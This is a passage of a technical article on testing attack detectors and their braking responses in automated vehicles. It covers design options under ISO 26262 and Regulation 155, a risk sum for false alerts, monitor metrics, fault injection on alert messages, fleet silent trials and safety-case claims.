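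Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep checking whether their security measures still work against new threats. A detector may therefore need a new threshold or a retrained network soon after researchers publish an attack. If the detector can trigger braking, the update may also change how often the car brakes unnecessarily. Engineers then need to repeat some safety tests before releasing it, which can make an urgent security fix take much longer.

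### Three designs for the alert path

Engineers can develop the detector to the level that braking requires, limit which actions its alerts can trigger, or place an independent check between the detector and the brakes.

| Design | Effect of a false alert | Effect of a missed attack | Updating the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector developed to the higher level | The car may still brake hard | The car gets no help from the detector | Slow, with safety evidence for each change |
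| Limited command | The car slows slightly | The car gets no help from the detector | Faster, if the limit stays the same |
| Independent check | The check may block the braking | The car gets no help unless the check can also act alone | Faster, if the check stays the same |

**Developing the detector to the higher level** involves stricter requirements, code reviews and tests, which make it less likely to crash or send a corrupt message. They don't make its alerts more accurate, so even a perfectly programmed PercepGuard would still raise the five false alerts an hour calculated earlier. This design is expensive and doesn't solve the main problem. It may still be necessary if the safety case relies on the alert to prevent a collision, because a detector that fails silently would then remove a protection that the car needs.

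Suppose the planner lets an alert slow the car at no more than 2 metres per second squared for 1.3 seconds. The car would lose at most 2.6 metres per second, or about 6 mph, which is less than the 10 to 20 mph that Tesla drivers typically reported losing in the braking investigation. If engineers rate severity at *S* = 1, exposure at *E* = 4 and controllability at *C* = 1, the total is 6, so quality management (QM) may be enough for the detector.

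The software that enforces the limit still needs the higher level, and it must be outside the detector so that a faulty detector cannot bypass it. It should also limit repeated requests. Otherwise, a detector stuck on "attack" could bring a car from 30 metres per second to a standstill in 15 seconds. However, gentle braking alone would not prevent a collision in the earlier example of a stationary vehicle 50 metres ahead, so the car still needs other evidence to trigger harder braking.

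ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between redundant elements if these are sufficiently independent. For example, an ASIL C requirement to prevent unnecessary braking could be divided between the detector, rated QM, and an independent check, rated ASIL C. The check must then meet the full requirement, but it can be much simpler than a neural network.

The check could use radar to confirm the alert, or it could test whether braking would be safe even if the alert is false. For instance, it could allow braking at 4 metres per second squared only if a rear radar detects no vehicle close behind. At 30 metres per second, a following driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs a gap of 45 metres. If the gap is smaller, the check could still allow gentle braking. However, this test may block hard braking when a real vehicle is hidden ahead.

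Independence between two elements is also harder to establish against an attacker. Safety engineers look for causes that could disable both at once, such as a shared power supply. They would have to consider that one attacker could deceive the front LiDAR and the rear radar together, even though this is unlikely to happen by accident.

Given published false positive rates, the most practical first step is to limit the braking command. An independent check can then allow harder braking when the evidence supports it.

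### Safety and security teams

Whichever design a company chooses, someone has to decide how many false alerts are acceptable. The security team would normally set the detector's threshold, and it wants to catch as many attacks as possible. The safety team is responsible for what happens when the car brakes. If the security team lowers the threshold to catch a new attack, it also changes how the car behaves in ordinary traffic.

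ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 both require communication between safety and security teams, but they let the company decide which team makes which decisions. A workable division would let the safety team set the highest permitted rate of false alerts for each response, the latest time an alert can arrive and still be useful, and the strongest permitted command. The security team would then choose the detector, protect its messages and show that the detector stays within those limits. Both teams would have to approve any change to the detector's threshold.

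The teams may also mean different things by the same word. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with different roles need a shared understanding of "safety" and "risk" to communicate efficiently. In Regulation 155, risk includes harm to an organisation, so a leak of customer data can be a high risk, whereas in ISO 26262, harm means injury or damage to people's health. A severity score from a security assessment therefore cannot simply be used as a safety rating. Approval authorities face a similar problem, and Regulation 155 requires them to have staff with both cyber security skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment.

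Responsibility becomes less clear when a separate company operates the cars. The UK's *UN R155* (2026), a presentation on operator risks, notes that the new automated driving rules permit a driving system to be terminated remotely. An attacker who broke into an operator's computers might therefore send unauthorised requests to its cars. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but it doesn't define how to manage risks from customers such as operators. The presentation proposes that manufacturers tell operators about these risks and the minimum security they expect. If a security operations centre can stop cars remotely after an alert, its commands also need authentication and limits, because a false command could stop a whole fleet.

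## Testing the alert and response together

A detector can catch every attack in a test and still leave the car no safer. Safety also depends on whether the alert arrives in time, whether the response prevents the harm, and what the response does in traffic when the alert is false. Besides measuring the detector's accuracy, engineers therefore have to test the detector, the alert's route and the response as one system.

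### A risk sum for the alert path

A simple sum combines the harm from attacks with the harm from false alerts:

*R* = *AH*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*] + *FcS*

The table defines the symbols and compares two responses to alerts from the same detector. *A* and *F* come from the earlier base-rate example, and the other values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Stop in the lane | Slow down gently |
|---|---|---|---|
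| *A* | Attacks per 100,000 driving hours | 1 | 1 |
| *H* | Average harm from an attack if the car does not respond | 1 | 1 |
| *m* | Share of attacks that the detector misses or catches too late | 10% | 10% |
| *q* | Share of timely detections after which the response fails to prevent the harm | 10% | 60% |
| *F* | False alerts per 100,000 driving hours | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| *c* | Chance that responding to a false alert causes harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
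| *S* | Severity of that harm, compared with *H* | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Stopping carries a risk of 10.19, with 0.19 from attacks and 10 from false alerts. Gentle slowing carries a risk of about 0.65, with 0.64 from attacks and 0.005 from false alerts. If the car only logs its alerts, the risk is 1 however good the detector is, because *q* is 100% and false alerts do no harm. With this detector, stopping is therefore about ten times as risky as logging, while gentle slowing is about a third less risky. Stopping becomes less risky than gentle slowing only if false alerts fall from five an hour to about one every 4.4 hours.

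By the same sum, improving the response would lower the risk more than improving the detector. With gentle slowing, a detector that missed nothing would lower the risk only from 0.65 to about 0.61, while halving the share of failed responses would lower it to about 0.38. In LD3's highway tests, for example, braking alone often failed even though the detector caught every attack.

A failed response can do more harm than no response, for example if the car pulls over into a cyclist whom the attacker has hidden from it. The sum does not include this extra harm.

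### How often researchers test the whole vehicle

To measure *q*, researchers have to run the complete driving software and let its commands change where the car goes next. Few had done so by 2022. The 53 papers that Shen and colleagues surveyed that year contained 63 attacks and defences. Only 16 of these (25.4%) had some form of whole-vehicle evaluation, while the other 47 were tested on a single component. The whole-vehicle share was 7.4% for camera-based object detection, the most studied component. By comparison, all the attack papers in a survey of drone security included whole-vehicle tests.

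Cost is one reason for testing components separately, since a suitable test vehicle can cost $250,000. But component tests can be misleading. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack could succeed against a camera's object detector up to 98% of the time without affecting object tracking. In their own simulations of attacks on stop-sign detection, which covered 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the component results often contradicted the whole-vehicle results.

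*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives a newer count. The team began with 9,748 papers from January 2017 to January 2024, narrowed these to 1,125 by venue and read 50 in full. Only 21 described an attack on a learned component and reported a resulting failure of the whole system. The team excluded papers that tested an attack only on a dataset or on footage from a manually driven car. This count is not comparable with the earlier 25.4%, because the team looked specifically for whole-system attacks and did not count defences.

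One of the 21 papers found that existing attacks for hiding objects failed to affect the whole vehicle because their designers had ignored properties such as its braking limits and sensor positions. Taking these into account raised the success rate by about 70%. A defence tested only against the older attacks could therefore seem to prevent crashes that would not have happened anyway.

### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

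Three metrics describe what a monitor adds to a system. Dario and colleagues used a simple version in their tests of runway-detection monitors:

- Safety gain is the share of all images on which the perception software is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the software is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the software is right but the monitor rejects its output.

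If *e* is the share of images with an error, *d* the monitor's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate, these are

safety gain = *ed*

residual hazard = *e*(1 − *d*)

availability cost = (1 − *e*)*f*

These figures depend on how common errors are, unlike the true positive rate. They also have to be read together. When Dario and colleagues added mild noise to the images, the monitor for unfamiliar images reduced the residual hazard to zero, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. The software had been right about 68% of them.

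### The fuzzy-monitor experiment

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied the same metrics to driving. Its monitor predicts when a camera-based object detector is likely to miss something, based on the weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as brightness. The monitor is "fuzzy" because an image can partly match a rule.

The monitor learned ten rules from 6,127 dashcam images. Two of these rules described conditions in which the object detector was unreliable, such as certain dark images of city streets at night. The team excluded these from the system's permitted operating conditions, which left 87% of the 2,626 test images. It then compared the fuzzy monitor with four others on hazardous misses, meaning cars directly ahead that the object detector missed.

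| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alerts | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

In every 10,000 images, the neural network caught 48 hazardous misses but also rejected 7,686 images without one. The fuzzy monitor rejected only 320 images, none of which contained a hazardous miss. The paper's summary states that the fuzzy monitor improves safety more than existing monitors do, but the table does not support this, because a monitor that never raised an alert would have been just as safe and would not have reduced availability.

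Salvi and colleagues argue that little safety was left to gain because the object detector was already restricted to conditions that suited it. Hazardous misses were indeed rare, at roughly 11 in the test images, so the comparison is also imprecise. Another reason for caution is that safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but here the total varies from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

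The experiment did not include a response. Its formula counts every alert about a real error as a safe outcome, which amounts to setting *q* to zero in the risk sum. It counts a false alert as lost availability but never as a cause of harm. The experiment also covered only ordinary errors, not errors caused by attacks.

The same metrics can include the response if engineers calculate them from the outcomes of complete drives:

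safety gain = (1/*n*) Σ(*S*_with − *S*_without)

residual hazard = (1/*n*) Σ(1 − *S*_with)

availability cost = (1/*n*) Σ(*M*_without − *M*_with)

Here *n* is the number of drives, *S* is 1 if a drive ends safely and 0 if it does not, and *M* is 1 if the car completes its trip. "With" and "without" refer to the alert and response together. Suppose 40 of 100 simulated attacks end in a collision without them and 15 do with them. The safety gain is 0.25 and the residual hazard is 0.15. If the response caused two of those 15 collisions, it prevented 27 of the original 40. Engineers should report both the collisions prevented and the collisions caused, because the net gain does not show the new ones.

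### From recorded data to a test track

No single test measures every term in the risk sum. A sequence of five tests can isolate most of them, starting with the cheapest:

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay recorded drives, with and without attacks | Missed and late detections (*m*), and false alerts (*F*) | The car's response, because a recording cannot change |
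| 2. Inject alerts without attacks | Harm from unnecessary responses (*c* and *S*) | The detector's accuracy |
| 3. Inject attacks with alerts disabled | Harm from undefended attacks (*H*) | The defence |
| 4. Run the attack, detector and response in a closed loop | Failed responses (*q*) | Differences between the simulator and a real car |
| 5. Repeat selected cases on a track | Real braking, steering and sensor behaviour | Rare events and dense traffic |

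Tests that use **injected alerts** need realistic traffic behind the car. In Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, the simulated vehicles around the car followed movements fixed in advance. This saved computing time and made very little difference, because the scenarios involved little interaction between vehicles. Fixed movements would be a serious flaw in a test of false braking, because the following car would never react. Engineers should vary the car's speed, the gap behind it and the road, and include bends where a sudden stop is harder to see.

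Attacks with alerts disabled provide the baseline. If an attack doesn't endanger the undefended car, a safe outcome with alerts enabled doesn't show that the response works. The closed-loop test should repeat the same attacks from the same starting conditions, so that any difference in outcome comes from the alert and the response. It should also include cases where the detector works but the response has little reliable sensor data to use, such as an attack on both the camera and the LiDAR.

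**Track tests** can reveal delays and sensor behaviour that the simulator gets wrong. Shen and colleagues found that results for representative attacks in an industry-grade simulator correlated highly with results in the physical world. They therefore recommend doing most tests in simulation and using real vehicles mainly to make the simulator more accurate. The correlation is weaker evidence for simulating responses, because a small error in modelled brake lag or tyre grip can change whether the simulated car stops in time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) surveys the difference between simulated and real tests, drawing on work that includes vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a real car reacts to simulated surroundings.

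### Late, missing, duplicated and forged alerts

All five tests could succeed only because every alert arrives correctly. Engineers therefore also have to deliberately damage, remove and fake alert messages, which is a form of fault injection.

| Fault | How to create it | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Late alert | Delay the message by increasing amounts | Respond in time up to a stated limit, and reassess an alert that has expired |
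| Missing alert | Stop the detector or drop its messages | Treat silence as a loss of protection, not as an all-clear |
| Duplicated alert | Send the same message several times | Respond once |
| Forged alert | Send a message without a valid key, replay an old one, or send a false one from a compromised detector | Reject the first two, and keep its response to the third within safe limits |

Engineers can find the longest tolerable alert delay by repeatedly halving the range of possible delays, which is more efficient than testing every delay. Sadeghi and colleagues used the same method to find how briefly a vehicle could vanish from the perception output and still cause a collision. If the car avoids a collision with an alert delay of 0.2 seconds but not with 1 second, the next test uses 0.6 seconds. The result is a deadline for that scenario, which engineers can compare with the longest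 delay they measure in the vehicle's software.

The message that ends an alert needs the same tests. If it gets lost, the car may stay in its lane long after the attack is over. If it arrives before the alert, the car may start responding to an attack that has already ended.

Duplicate alerts can turn a mild response into a strong one. In the earlier example of a limited command, one alert could slow the car by at most 2.6 metres per second. If the planner treated three copies as separate alerts, the car could slow by 7.8 metres per second (28 km/h).

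A forged alert is most dangerous when combined with a real attack. If an attacker creates false LiDAR points and also forges an alert that blames the camera, the car may give the LiDAR more weight, which strengthens the attack. Engineers should therefore test false alerts that name the wrong sensor during an attack, as well as false alerts on an otherwise normal drive.

### Silent trials in a fleet

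Simulations and track tests contain only the traffic that engineers thought to include. In a silent trial, cars run the detector and the response software during ordinary driving, but the response commands go to a log instead of the steering and brakes. Engineers can then see how often each car would have slowed or stopped, how hard it would have braked, and how close the vehicle behind was.

This is a good way to measure false activations, including those that persist over many frames. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers 10,000 hours daily. If there were no false activations, it would take about three days to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours. Showing that it is below one per million hours would take 300 days, and engineers would have to start again if they changed the detector's threshold during that time.

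A silent trial can't measure whether a response is safe. The car behind never has to react, so the log might record that it was 20 metres away, but not whether its driver would have braked in time. The record also becomes less realistic after the first simulated command, because a car that had really slowed down would soon be in a different place, with different objects in view and perhaps different alerts.

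Engineers also learn little about missed attacks from a silent trial. The fleet may not encounter any attacks during the trial, and a missed attack leaves no alert to review. If the detector catches a real attack, an analyst who finds nothing unusual in the recording may count it as a false activation. Engineers still need staged attacks to measure *m* and *q*.

### The limit of zero failures

A test without failures does not prove that failures are impossible. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

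*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

LD3's main test used 562 attack traces. If these were independent trials, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.53%, or one in 188. The traces came from a limited set of recorded drives, so the real uncertainty is larger. To bring the bound below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure.

The formula also assumes that future attacks resemble a random sample of the tested ones, but an attacker can search for cases that the sample missed. Sadeghi and colleagues tuned their driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical perception errors in each scenario, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the collision rate. A directed search then found perception errors that caused a failure in each of the five scenarios.

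Most of these errors looked minor by the usual measures of perception quality, on which they generally scored above the 99th percentile. In one left turn, the car failed even though the perception output contained 389 correct detections and only one missed one, with an average position error of 6 centimetres. Small random changes to the errors often prevented the failure, so random testing would seldom find such cases.

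The researchers injected the errors directly into the perception output, and a real attacker may not be able to control them as precisely. Still, a test of an alert and response should combine random sampling, to estimate how often ordinary conditions cause failures, with a search by someone who knows the defence and tries to defeat it. Only three of the eight defence papers in Shen and colleagues' survey included a test against such an adaptive attacker.

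### From detection to a safe outcome in a safety case

The results of these tests can support the safety case that the new rules on automated driving require from manufacturers. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review how detectors of unfamiliar data can contribute to a safety case. They recommend measurable requirements, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of simply asking for a "robust" detector. They also recommend a strategy that sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the underlying problem.

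Hodge and colleagues warn against treating accuracy as safety, because even a detector that is right 99% of the time can allow serious hazards. They also cite a criticism that general patterns for safety cases do not capture how evidence about a learned component affects the whole system. For an alert path, a more specific argument could make these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The analysis covers the attacks that could cause serious harm | A list of attacks, and tests of each with alerts disabled |
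| The detector catches these attacks early enough | True positive rates and delays for each attack, including adaptive ones |
| The alert reaches the planner intact and before the deadline | The longest measured delay, and tests with faulty and forged messages |
| The planner chooses a suitable response | Tests of every kind of alert, including ambiguous and wrong ones |
| The response leads to a safe outcome with the sensors that remain | Closed-loop simulations and track tests |
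| False alerts do not cause unacceptable harm | Silent fleet trials for their frequency, and injected alerts for their consequences |
| The earlier claims stay true after release | Monitoring, reports of new attacks, and repeated tests after each update |

To reach a safe outcome, the vehicle must detect the attack, deliver the alert, choose a response and carry it out, and each step depends on the one before. If each step succeeds 95% of the time when the previous one has succeeded, the whole chain succeeds only about 81% of the time. Even strong evidence that the detector works therefore cannot replace a test of the response.

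Salvi and colleagues' safety case for their object detector shows how much can depend on one link. It estimates how often the vehicle would crash into a stopped car by multiplying three numbers: how often the vehicle meets one, how often the detector misses it, and how often a miss leads to a crash. At 40 km/h, with a stopped car every 500 metres, the vehicle meets 80 an hour. The detector misses about 23% of them, and the team cautiously assumes that every miss causes a crash, which would mean about 18 crashes an hour.

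The real figure must be far lower, because the team says a crash requires 14 missed frames in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. If each miss had a 50% chance of being followed by another, the chance would be about one in 35,000. Both cases fit the same single-image results, so only tests of the tracker, planner and brakes over time can show which estimate is closest.

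Engineers also need to keep the safety case up to date. Hodge and colleagues say a system should keep checking its requirements during operation and log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. For an alert path, a violation could be an alert that missed its deadline or a stop that left the car in a dangerous place. If engineers change only the detector's threshold, they may not need to repeat the track tests of the response.
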